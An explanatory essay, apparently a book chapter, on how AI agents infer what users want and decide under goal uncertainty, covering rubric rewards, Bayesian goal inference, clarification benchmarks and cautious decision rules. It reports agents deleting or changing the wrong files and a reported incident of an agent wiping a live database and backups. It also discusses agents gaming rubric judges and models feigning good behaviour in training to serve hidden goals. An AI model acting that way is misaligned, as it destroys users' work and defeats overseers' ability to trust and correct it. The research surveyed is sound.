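A program that checks whether an answer is considerate or an explanation is clear is much harder to write than one that checks the position of a cup. Developers who train language models therefore also use criteria in ordinary language and have another model apply them.

An early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels for harmful answers with a short list of principles. A model compared pairs of answers using these principles, and its choices became the training data for the network that supplied the reward. The method's aims included making the rules governing the AI's behaviour easier to see and letting developers change the objective without collecting new human labels.

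A rubric is more specific, because it lists what a good response to a particular request should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward combines several criteria, each with its own weight:

reward = Σ weight × score / Σ weight

The score for a criterion can be 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is whether an answer matches the correct one, this becomes the standard method for training models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

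A rubric for Omar's request might give 5 points for removing all dirty dishes, 3 for not losing or breaking anything, and 2 for leaving the surface empty. A robot that removed the dishes and left the puzzle would score 8 out of 10, while one that also boxed the puzzle would score 10, if the judge did not count boxing it as breaking something. Adding a criterion worth 4 points for leaving unfinished activities alone would reverse the order, because leaving the puzzle would then score 12 out of 14 and boxing it would score 10.

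These weights measure how much each criterion should count, so giving an empty surface 2 points out of 10 does not mean there is a 20 percent chance that Omar wants one. If he does need the whole table, the extra criterion is a mistake, and the robot's score will not reveal it. Once someone writes the rubric, the uncertainty about what Omar wants is lost. He could read the rubric and correct it, which would be harder with a neural network trained on ratings.

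Rubrics have spread quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that uses material from the web to compile a separate rubric for each open-ended question. The survey also reports that combining rubrics with automatically checked answers worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have also used rubrics for tasks involving images. In all these uses, the agent's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the agent may learn to get a favourable verdict without meeting the criterion.

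### Estimating how likely the words are

A language model can also supply one part of a Bayesian calculation. Instead of asking it what Omar wants, a program can ask how likely he would be to say "clear the table" if he wanted a particular thing. If his words and actions are independent once the goal is fixed, then

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the robot starts by giving each of Omar's two possible goals a probability of 50 percent. Someone who wanted only the plates gone would often mention plates, so the language model gives "clear the table" a probability of 10 percent if that is Omar's goal and 30 percent if he wants the table empty. The robot is now 75 percent confident that he wants the table empty. Then Omar fits another piece into the puzzle. If this is 60 percent likely when he wants to keep the puzzle out and 10 percent likely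 when he doesn't, the robot's confidence that he wants the table empty falls to 33 percent. It can take the plates away in the meantime, because that helps under both goals.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied what people reveal when they ask for a flight. If someone picks an expensive JetBlue flight, the choice alone suggests that they may like expensive flights. If they call it "the JetBlue flight," their words suggest that the airline is what matters. The researchers therefore assumed that people choose words partly to identify a flight and partly to describe their preferences:

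P(words | preferences) = α × P(words | preferences, via the flight) + (1 − α) × P(words | preferences, directly)

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5, giving the two purposes equal weight. They paired up online workers for 813 games. In each game, one player received hidden preferences about features such as airline, price and number of stops, and had to convey them to the other while asking for flights. The researchers then tested whether their model could use the messages to pick the best of three flights in new sets of options. It succeeded 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A version that used only the flights people's words pointed to scored 52.8 percent, and one that used only the descriptions of preferences scored 57.8 percent. Knowing three of the eight hidden preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2 percent.

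The model keeps its posterior over the user's preferences from one message to the next but uses only the average to choose a flight. This loses nothing in a single choice, because the reward is a weighted sum of the flight's features, so the average preferences favour the same flight as the full posterior. The average would be a poor guide to when to ask a question, though, because it is the same whether the model thinks the user is equally likely to love or hate JetBlue or is sure the user doesn't care.

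*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) went further by using the full posterior to choose actions. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that a person plans for both themselves and the assistant, then mentions part of the plan. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan and lists short commands the person might give. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to use their actual words if they meant each command. CLIPS combines these estimates with the noisy-choice model of the person's actions, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

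The assistant does not count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, it could stand still and then infer from its own inaction that the person needed no help with their goal.

The main test had 30 puzzles. In each, a person wanted one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and gave the assistant one instruction. The researchers also asked 100 people to infer the goal and choose how the assistant should help.

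| Who or what interpreted the instruction | Average probability given to the true goal | Precision of the help chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 74% | 97% |
| CLIPS, using words only | 55% | 90% |
| CLIPS, using actions only | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 29% | 39% |
| Human participants | 67% | 83% |

Precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were among the best available. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so we can't use its result to judge current models. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is more lasting evidence that words and actions are worth combining. On 25 household problems, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 63 percent, compared with 37 percent from words alone and 25 percent from actions alone. In one problem, a person put out three plates and asked for "the forks and knives,"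 and the assistant had to infer that three of each were needed.

CLIPS also accounted for its uncertainty about the goal when choosing what to do. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems the person might want. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to list every possible goal in advance, and the system could not ask questions. If Omar wanted the table cleared so that he could carry it outside, a robot with only two goals on its list could not discover this.

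### Letting the model propose the goals

Later systems also use the language model to propose the goals. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), the model role-plays a person with each proposed goal, and a program extracts the probability that this person would say what the user said. For example, "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

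*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called GOOD, which adds and removes possible goals during a conversation. One version compares the goals in pairs and keeps those that usually win. The win rates express uncertainty, but they are not a posterior distribution because they need not add up to one.

The researchers tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions, using possible answers in place of goals. When the candidates always included the correct answer, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking the model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded 33 percent of the time, about the same as the other methods. The test was small and didn't use real goals, but it suggests that generating the right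 goal can be harder than recognising it among the candidates.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added actions and questions. Their robot helps someone cook without knowing the recipe. A language model lists and scores the dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and the robot favours actions that would be useful for the dishes on the list. It asks a question when

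−Σ p log p > C × log n

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, which measures its uncertainty, and n is the number of goals it is considering. C is the penalty for interrupting, which rises after each question and then falls again. With probabilities of 67 and 33 percent for Omar's two goals, the entropy is about 92 percent of its maximum, so a robot using this rule would ask him about the puzzle unless C was at least 0.92.

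In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the system averaged 4.9 unnecessary steps when it asked no questions. When it asked questions and used a larger language model, the average fell to 3.1, and its top guess was correct 79 percent of the time. It asked roughly two questions per session. GOOD took 13.4 unnecessary steps, but it had no access to the person's earlier actions when choosing what to do. The simulated people never changed their minds or made mistakes, and the tests with a real robot involved only three trials.

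Newer work trains language models to do more of the inference themselves. Calculating how likely someone's actions are under each possible goal can require a new plan for every goal, so *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce possible goals and their probabilities directly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models trained to recommend flights, including one that learned from a Bayesian assistant with explicit beliefs about the user's preferences. Such a model could still represent doubt about what Omar wants. But if it became too confident that he wanted an empty table, it would be harder to find out whether it had misjudged his words or ignored the puzzle piece he had just added.

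## How well language models infer what people mean

Omar's robot should notice that his words leave unclear what to do with the puzzle before it touches it. Researchers test for this by removing information from the instructions for a task that an agent can complete when the instructions are full. They record whether the agent notices the gap, asks about it or guesses. Most of these tests involve writing software or operating a computer, where a program can check what the agent did.

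### Guessing instead of asking

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests much like Maria's. They built 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, and wrote each request in 32 versions. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the object, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. A vague version might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit. They tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and let the agents act without asking permission for each step.

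When the agents acted, they crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, either by changing the wrong object or by doing more than the job required. Vague references to the object caused most of the wrong-object errors. Signs that the request concerned a shared or live system hardly made the agents less likely to act. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit, so agents probably do better on everyday requests. Such errors also happen outside the laboratory, however. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups.

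An agent can choose correctly by luck, without understanding what a person meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which an agent has to work out which item on a website a person means, using images from the person's point of view. Four models made 112 attempts and chose the right item 78 times. Three of them, Terra, Gemini and Doubao, accounted for 64 of these successes. In 55 of the 64, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and the agent had received an answer that settled which item the person meant in only three.

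Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they removed, obscured or contradicted three to five essential details that an agent could not look up or guess. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of these details. With every detail supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask for the details, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39 percent of the database tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5 percent. No model solved more than 10 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

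The agents were better at noticing gaps than these pass rates suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, but an agent with a 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 14 percent of the time in a single attempt. But on the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36 percent of the gaps, and between 44 and 74 percent of each model's questions did not address any gap.

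Many gaps also became visible only after work had started. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not inspect the databases, it found 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could inspect them. Similarly, a robot might not know to ask Omar about the puzzle until it had seen the table.

### Missing goals and missing rules

How an agent handles an incomplete instruction depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and either made the goal, the context or a constraint ambiguous or left it out. The context includes details such as which data source to use, and a constraint might forbid the agent to open certain files. They tested five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context window. They ran every combination three times, for a total of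 20,160 runs.

| What the researchers changed | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
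| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often failed to finish when they had no clear goal. When a constraint was left unstated, they finished as often as before but almost always broke it. The 4.7 percent figure shows how rarely the agents checked what they were allowed to do. It doesn't measure disobedience, because nobody can fairly expect an agent to obey a rule it has never seen. If nobody had told Maria's agent about the firm's rule on records, it would probably have deleted the files without asking whether one existed.

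The agents in this experiment never received replies, so the last column is an estimate. For each run, Huang and colleagues calculated

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the same system's success rate on that task with full instructions. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question gets the agent all the missing information. Even so, estimated success is 3.2 percent when a constraint is missing, because the agents seldom asked in those runs.

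How often agents asked questions also depended on the harness, the software around the model. With three of the harnesses, agents asked in about 9 to 11 percent of the runs with incomplete instructions, and with the fourth they asked in 27 percent. A model's tendency to guess therefore depends partly on software that developers can change without retraining the model.

### What asking adds

Agents do much better when they ask questions and someone answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) found that interaction improved performance on vague programming tasks by up to 74 percent. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from longer tasks. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task in one tool-use set within three attempts. Its success rate on that set fell to 60.5 percent with one piece missing and 38.7 percent with two. Letting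 it question a simulated user raised those rates by 13 and 42 percentage points respectively.

Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models too few. They also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could mislead an agent more than leaving the detail out, because the agent confidently assumed a meaning instead of noticing the gap. The *AM-Bench* estimates fit this finding, since answers would have added 24 points when the goal was missing but only 7 when it was ambiguous. Omar's "clear the table" is vague in this way, and it is more dangerous than a request with an obvious gap because it sounds complete.

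*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, measures an agent's understanding of what a client wants separately from the software it builds. It uses 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and instructions to clarify it, and could ask a simulated client unlimited questions before starting work. One copy of the agent then built the software, while another copy with the same information answered questions about what the client wanted. There were 512 of these questions across the jobs.

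GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent on the questions and delivering software that passed every test in 67 percent of jobs. The other eight models scored 72 to 84 percent on the questions and passed 39 to 63 percent of the jobs. For two smaller models, Li and colleagues also measured how much the conversation had helped:

| Model | Jobs passed without asking | Jobs passed after asking | Jobs passed with full requirements |
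|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed more than half of the gap for both models. The agents did far better here than in *HiL-Bench*, probably in part because they were told to ask and did not have to decide for themselves whether they needed to. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the models were also newer and a single missed detail did not count against them in the same way.

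The models rarely failed because they misunderstood an answer. Of the requirements that the simulated client fully explained, they later got between 2.8 and 6.4 percent wrong. But the client was a language model with a complete, unchanging list of requirements. Real clients change their minds, and sometimes they discover what they want only after seeing something they don't want.

Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask 84 percent of the time across vague and complete instructions. Agents using some rival methods asked about as often but were less accurate in deciding when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and what it learned from one of two kinds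 of task carried over to the other.

### Probabilities for each interpretation

An agent can ask a question without explicit probabilities, but it needs them to act on a posterior over goals. Ordinary use of a language model tends to hide these probabilities. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that models often give a single answer to an ambiguous request without mentioning the other readings. It proposes giving several answers, each labelled with the interpretation behind it. This works for a written reply, but Maria's agent has to choose between deleting the files and keeping them.

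*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes a way to get the probabilities. A model lists the possible meanings of a question, groups similar ones, and assigns each group a probability, totaling 1. A simpler method is to have the model give one score between 0 and 1 for how ambiguous the question is. That score might make Omar's robot more careful, but the robot could not tell from it that the puzzle was the thing to be careful about.

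Whether such probabilities can be trusted depends partly on the model's calibration. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, in 70 percent of the cases where it gives a probability of 70 percent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that training a model to be helpful and safe systematically degrades its calibration. Most people use models that have had this training. The paper recommends that developers publish calibration results with every model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and suggests rewarding calibration directly during training.

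A well-calibrated model may still be poor at predicting what a particular person wants. Suppose 400 managers each ask an agent to "clear out" some old files, and 280 of them want the files deleted. One model gives every manager a 70 percent probability of wanting deletion, which reflects only what people typically mean by the phrase. Another model uses each manager's past requests. It gives 300 managers a 90 percent probability, and 270 of them want deletion. It gives the other 100 a 10 percent probability, and 10 of them want deletion. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more useful to an individual manager.

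The Brier score averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The model that knows only the typical meaning scores 0.21, while the one that looks at past requests scores 0.09.

Even in typical cases, language models have trouble when people disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared how people's and models' judgements were distributed across the emotions a text might express. After statistical correction, the best of four general-purpose models was still substantially further from the human distribution than a model trained on human judgements. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had more success with opinions. It corrected the predictions of four Llama models using data from two sets of questions, then tested them on a third.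 The average score for matching people's opinions rose in all three such tests, in one case from 64 to 77.

Emotions and opinions are only a rough guide to intentions, and both studies measure how well a model predicts a group. To check the probabilities a model assigns to Maria's possible intentions, researchers would need many ambiguous requests and a reliable record of what each speaker meant. The average probability that CLIPS gave the true goal is not enough, because it does not show how often the system was right at each level of confidence.

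### Finding out what one person wants

Most tests of clarifying questions avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance what the user meant. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the researchers delete words such as "black" or "leather" from a shopping request. If the agent flags the request as ambiguous, it receives the original version. The deleted words count as the user's intention, so the test cannot include a shopper who has not yet thought about colour.

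*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) addresses cases where people are still unclear about their own preferences. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks the user open questions and uses the conversation to make decisions on the user's behalf. A user writing a prompt has to think of everything that matters, which is hard because people have limited insight into their own preferences. Labelling examples is easier, but the labels do not show the user's reasons. The researchers found that conversation could overcome many of the problems with both. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses Bayesian methods for the same purpose.

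Open questions can also reveal goals that were missing from the agent's list. If the robot asks Omar, "Do you want the puzzle moved?", it can learn only about the puzzle. If it asks what he needs the table for, he might say he wants to carry it outside. The robot could then give much less weight to what people usually mean by "clear the table".

### The dispute over understanding values

Language models' skill at interpreting requests has also revived an older argument about how hard it is to specify a goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, had long illustrated the risk from AI with machines that follow instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person wishes their mother were further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of the building. Soares warned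 in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit its designers' intentions poorly.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that instructions can fail because they don't capture what the person wants, or because whoever receives them doesn't want to carry them out. He read MIRI's work as predicting that both problems would be hard to solve for AI. He thought GPT-4 showed that capturing what people want was easier than MIRI had suggested, because it usually did what he intended rather than what he had literally asked, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

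Barnett was impressed that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. This took more than understanding human values, since a machine could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. He expected that developers would soon be able to use such answers as an adequate "human value function", although they would still have to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rated as good. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to remain ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

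Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the hard part is getting a goal into a machine's preferences, and that complicated values make this harder because more has to go right. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might use the bearings, but making them was never the main obstacle to building one.

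Bensinger argued that a system's preferences should be harder to get right than its beliefs. The faulty reasoning that produces false beliefs will also spoil the system's other work. But a system that does not value human welfare can be just as good at astronomy or economics, so becoming more capable does not correct its preferences. One commenter objected that developers can correct preferences themselves by rewarding the right behaviour during training. Bensinger answered that a system with an unrelated goal might behave equally well in training if it believed that good behaviour would serve that goal.

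Another participant reduced Barnett's proposal to a few lines of code that call GPT and ask it what is good. A critic responded that the code could instead dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody would call this progress. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison unfair because developers can build a language model into the system that makes decisions, while a stranger on the phone would lack the context and speed to advise on every one.

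Yudkowsky saw a small reason for optimism in language models, because readable sentences might become central to how an advanced AI thinks. But he would not want a model's predictions about moral conversation to govern a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world. He thought the training data lacked such goals because people do not hold them. Another commenter disagreed that the data lacked them, since people do write about these ideas.

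In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further and argues that GPT-4's ethical behaviour is more likely to reflect alignment that generalises well than to be a pretence. He accepts that this does not prove smarter systems will be easy to align.

### What the experiments can settle

The results from *SWE-Clar* support Barnett's narrower claim. After talking to a client, GPT-6 Astra could explain most of what the client wanted in words that anyone could check, without anyone having to write a formula. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored 30 points lower on the same questions when it could not ask the client anything, so an agent must learn much of what it needs to know from the client rather than from its general knowledge of people. A function that judged outcomes as well as the average person would still not have shown whether Maria needed the bridge files.

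Barnett also wrote that he did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically on tasks like filling a cauldron, a reference to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that floods a room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fetch water. The deletion of PocketOS's database was a dramatic failure, and the results in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggest that similar mistakes are easy to provoke. But the coding agents mostly failed by picking the wrong object, not by pursuing their instructions without limit as the broom did, and they would have avoided many of their mistakes by asking a question.

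Some results look like the gap that Yudkowsky and Bensinger describe between knowing what people want and caring about it. Trinh and colleagues found that some agents recognised that they were uncertain and still made the error. In *SWE-Clar*, a model correctly explained but failed to implement 6 to 8 percent of requirements. More ordinary explanations are that an agent may lack the skill to build what it can describe, and that training that rewards finished tasks may teach it to continue when it is uncertain. The improvement after training on when to ask fits these explanations and shows that developers can correct at least this behaviour.

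That improvement does not answer Bensinger, because he expects a capable system to behave well under training whatever its goals are. Testing his claim would require putting an agent in a situation where it could gain by misreading its user and did not expect anyone to notice. The tests of clarifying questions measure only whether an agent finds out what the user meant and acts on it. An agent that asked Maria about the files in order to help her would get the same score as one that asked only because it had been rewarded for asking questions.

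## Choosing an action when the goal is uncertain

An agent that has estimated what its user wants still needs a rule for acting on the estimate. Suppose a user tells an agent to free some disk space, and the agent finds an old project folder. Deleting the folder is worth +10 if the user wants it deleted and −60 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent estimates a 90 percent chance that the user wants the folder deleted, and it cannot ask for now.

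### Averaging the possible goals

The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. For deletion this is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3

so the agent deletes the folder. An agent with no doubts at all, whose fixed reward function gave 3 points for deletion, would do exactly the same.

The two agents would also agree in longer tasks. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for an agent that maximises expected value under a posterior is the optimal policy for one fixed reward function, the average. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the situations it leads to. The weights, w, depend on the policy and the environment but not on which reward function is right. If R is the unknown reward function and E is the average over the posterior, then

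E[w · R] = w · E[R]

Ramachandran and Amir welcomed this result because planning for one reward function is much easier than planning for many. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent planning this way ignores the uncertainty that their method, inverse reward design, was meant to give it.

The average takes the stakes into account. If the probability that the user wanted the folder deleted fell below about 86 percent, the expected value would turn negative and the agent would leave the folder alone. But the agent is no more cautious than that when it is unsure, so an action with a 10 percent risk of destroying the user's work can score the same as one with a certain gain of 3 points. The result also assumes the agent will learn nothing more about the goal. If it might learn more, it has a reason to prefer actions it can reverse.

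### More cautious rules

The agent would leave the folder alone under several other rules. In the table, g is a possible goal and R(a, g) is the value of action a if the user wants g.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Result for the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Maximise Σ P(g) × R(a, g) | 3 for deleting, 0 for doing nothing: delete |
| Worst case (maximin) | Maximise the lowest R(a, g) | −60 for deleting, 0 for doing nothing: leave it |
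| Minimax regret | Minimise the largest gap between R(a, g) and the best possible value under g | 60 for deleting, 10 for doing nothing: leave it |
| Limit on harm | Reject a if P(harm) is above 5% | 10%: leave it |
| Plausible interpretations | Reject a if any plausible g forbids it | Leave it, if 10% counts as plausible |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the worst-case rule with minimax regret. Suppose the user could restore most of the folder, so that the loss from wrongly deleting it was only 5. An agent using the worst-case rule would still leave the folder alone, because −5 is worse than 0. An agent using minimax regret would delete it, because the regret from wrongly deleting it would be 5 and the regret from wrongly keeping it would be 10. Neither rule uses the probabilities, so an agent using the worst-case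 rule would leave the folder alone even if the chance of a mistake were one in a billion.

A limit on the probability of harm has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how bad the harm would be. If the chance of a mistake were 4 percent, the limit would allow the deletion even if the folder held ten years of work and losing it had a value of −6,000. The expected value of the deletion would then be about −230.

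The last two rules can also disagree. Suppose ten readings of the instruction would protect the folder, and each has a probability of 1 percent. Together they put the risk at 10 percent, so a 5 percent limit blocks the deletion. A rule that considers only readings with a probability of at least 2 percent would ignore all ten and allow it. Under the firm's rule on records, by contrast, a single improbable reading could block a deletion despite adding little to the overall risk.

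An AI could reject any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that this rule would be perfectly safe if the AI kept track of every plausible hypothesis, because the correct one would be among them. Including a wrong hypothesis only makes the AI too cautious, but leaving out a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Sampling hypotheses from the AI's own neural network will not reveal the missing one, because the network gives it almost no probability. Bengio suggests searching more widely and including all the theories that people have written down.

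### The scale and zero point of each goal

The figure of −60 has to come from somewhere. If wrongly deleting the folder cost 120 instead, the expected value would be

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−120) = −3

and the agent would leave the folder alone.

The user's behaviour may not show which figure is right. A person who wants to keep the folder and always chooses the best action will keep it in either case. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that optimal behaviour determines a reward function only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal. Doubling every reward is one such change, so doubling the rewards in just one hypothesis would leave the agent's posterior the same but could reverse its decision.

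Noisy choices reveal more about how strong a person's preferences are, because in the noisy-choice model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The same paper shows that noisy choices determine the scale of those preferences if the agent already knows β, which sets how reliably the person chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a matching result for another common model of imperfect behaviour. But if β is unknown, choices alone cannot separate it from the strength of a preference. To compare the two hypotheses about the folder, the agent therefore has to assume something about how careful the user would be under each.

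Philosophers study a similar problem, which is how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains that a probability-weighted sum gives undue weight to a theory whose values happen to be expressed in millionths of a unit, because its numbers are larger. It also suggests that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may not have a common scale.

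*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes rescaling the theories so that their values have equal variance, which is meant to give each theory equal influence. If the agent rescaled the values of its two options this way, the gain of 10 and the loss of 60 would become the same size. It would then follow the more probable hypothesis and delete the folder, even if the loss were 6 million. The choice of units would no longer matter, but the agent would also lose the information that one mistake is much worse than the other.

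Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this method and others like it can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory. Suppose there are three folders and three equally likely hypotheses, each saying that the user needs a different folder and wants the other two deleted. Each hypothesis assigns a value of 10 to deleting each unwanted folder and −60 to deleting the needed one. If the agent rescales the values for each folder separately, it will delete all three, because two of the three hypotheses favour each deletion. But every hypothesis gives the three deletions a total value of 10 + 10 − 60 = −40.

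The worst-case rule's choice depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed when they chose a planning method for inverse reward design. The agent could just as well assign 0 to deleting the folder under both hypotheses. Doing nothing would then be worth −10 if the user wanted the folder deleted and +60 if not. The differences between the options are the same as before, but the worst case is now −10 for doing nothing and 0 for deleting, so an agent using the worst-case rule deletes the folder. Expected value and minimax regret give the same answers as before.

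Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried giving the robot's starting position the same value under every hypothesis, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average behaviour from training as the reference point worked better in their tests. They thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

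### Planning for the worst few percent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combined expected value with attention to bad outcomes. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × average value in the worst cases

The designer chooses what share of the posterior counts as the worst cases, such as 5 percent. When λ is 1, the agent follows the ordinary expected-value rule, and when λ is 0, it considers only the worst cases. In the folder example, deletion has a value of −60 in all of the worst 5 percent of cases, so the agent would delete the folder only if λ were above about 0.95.

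Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory that could replace machine parts or let the machines age. Replacement was expensive. Waiting was usually cheap, but it carried a small risk of very high costs, and that risk grew as a machine aged. The policy never replaced parts when λ was 1, but when λ was 0 it always replaced them at the oldest stage and sometimes did so earlier. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 had slightly lower expected value but much better results in the worst cases.

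The reference point also mattered in another test, where the agent saw a demonstration that visited only white squares and so did not know how large the penalty for red squares was. The version that considered only the worst cases took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also have a high penalty. The equally cautious version avoided red completely when Brown and colleagues measured performance relative to the demonstrator's.

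"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" (BROIL) warns that focusing only on unlikely disasters can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. It also states that BROIL does not guarantee safety. The method protects only against goals that the posterior includes.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) uses a simpler penalty, which subtracts the variance of the reward from its expected value. While the agent was still unsure of the reward function, it took very safe routes that earned much less. Deleting the folder has a reward variance of 441, so it scores 3 − 441 = −438. The penalty has to be scaled to the reward's units, because dividing every value by 1,000 would divide the variance by a million, and the agent would then delete the folder.

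Another option is to penalise actions that an overseer considers suspicious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) scores each action as

U − λ × Δ

where U is the action's usefulness and Δ is a penalty based on the overseer's signals. If a safe default action is always available and the overseer separates every harmful action from it clearly enough, a large enough λ prevents all harm. A less discerning overseer requires a larger λ. For example, if U is 3 for deletion and 0 for doing nothing, and doing nothing has no penalty, a Δ of 0.5 for deletion requires a λ of 6. A Δ of 0.05 requires a λ of 60, which could also block many harmless actions.

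### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on risk that would hold even if the most probable theory of the world were wrong. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss the danger, but the highest estimate of harm from any member must be at least as high as the correct member's.

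Some conceivable theory predicts harm from almost any action, so the guardrail consults only the more credible ones. It ranks theories by posterior probability, then keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never too low at any time, as long as

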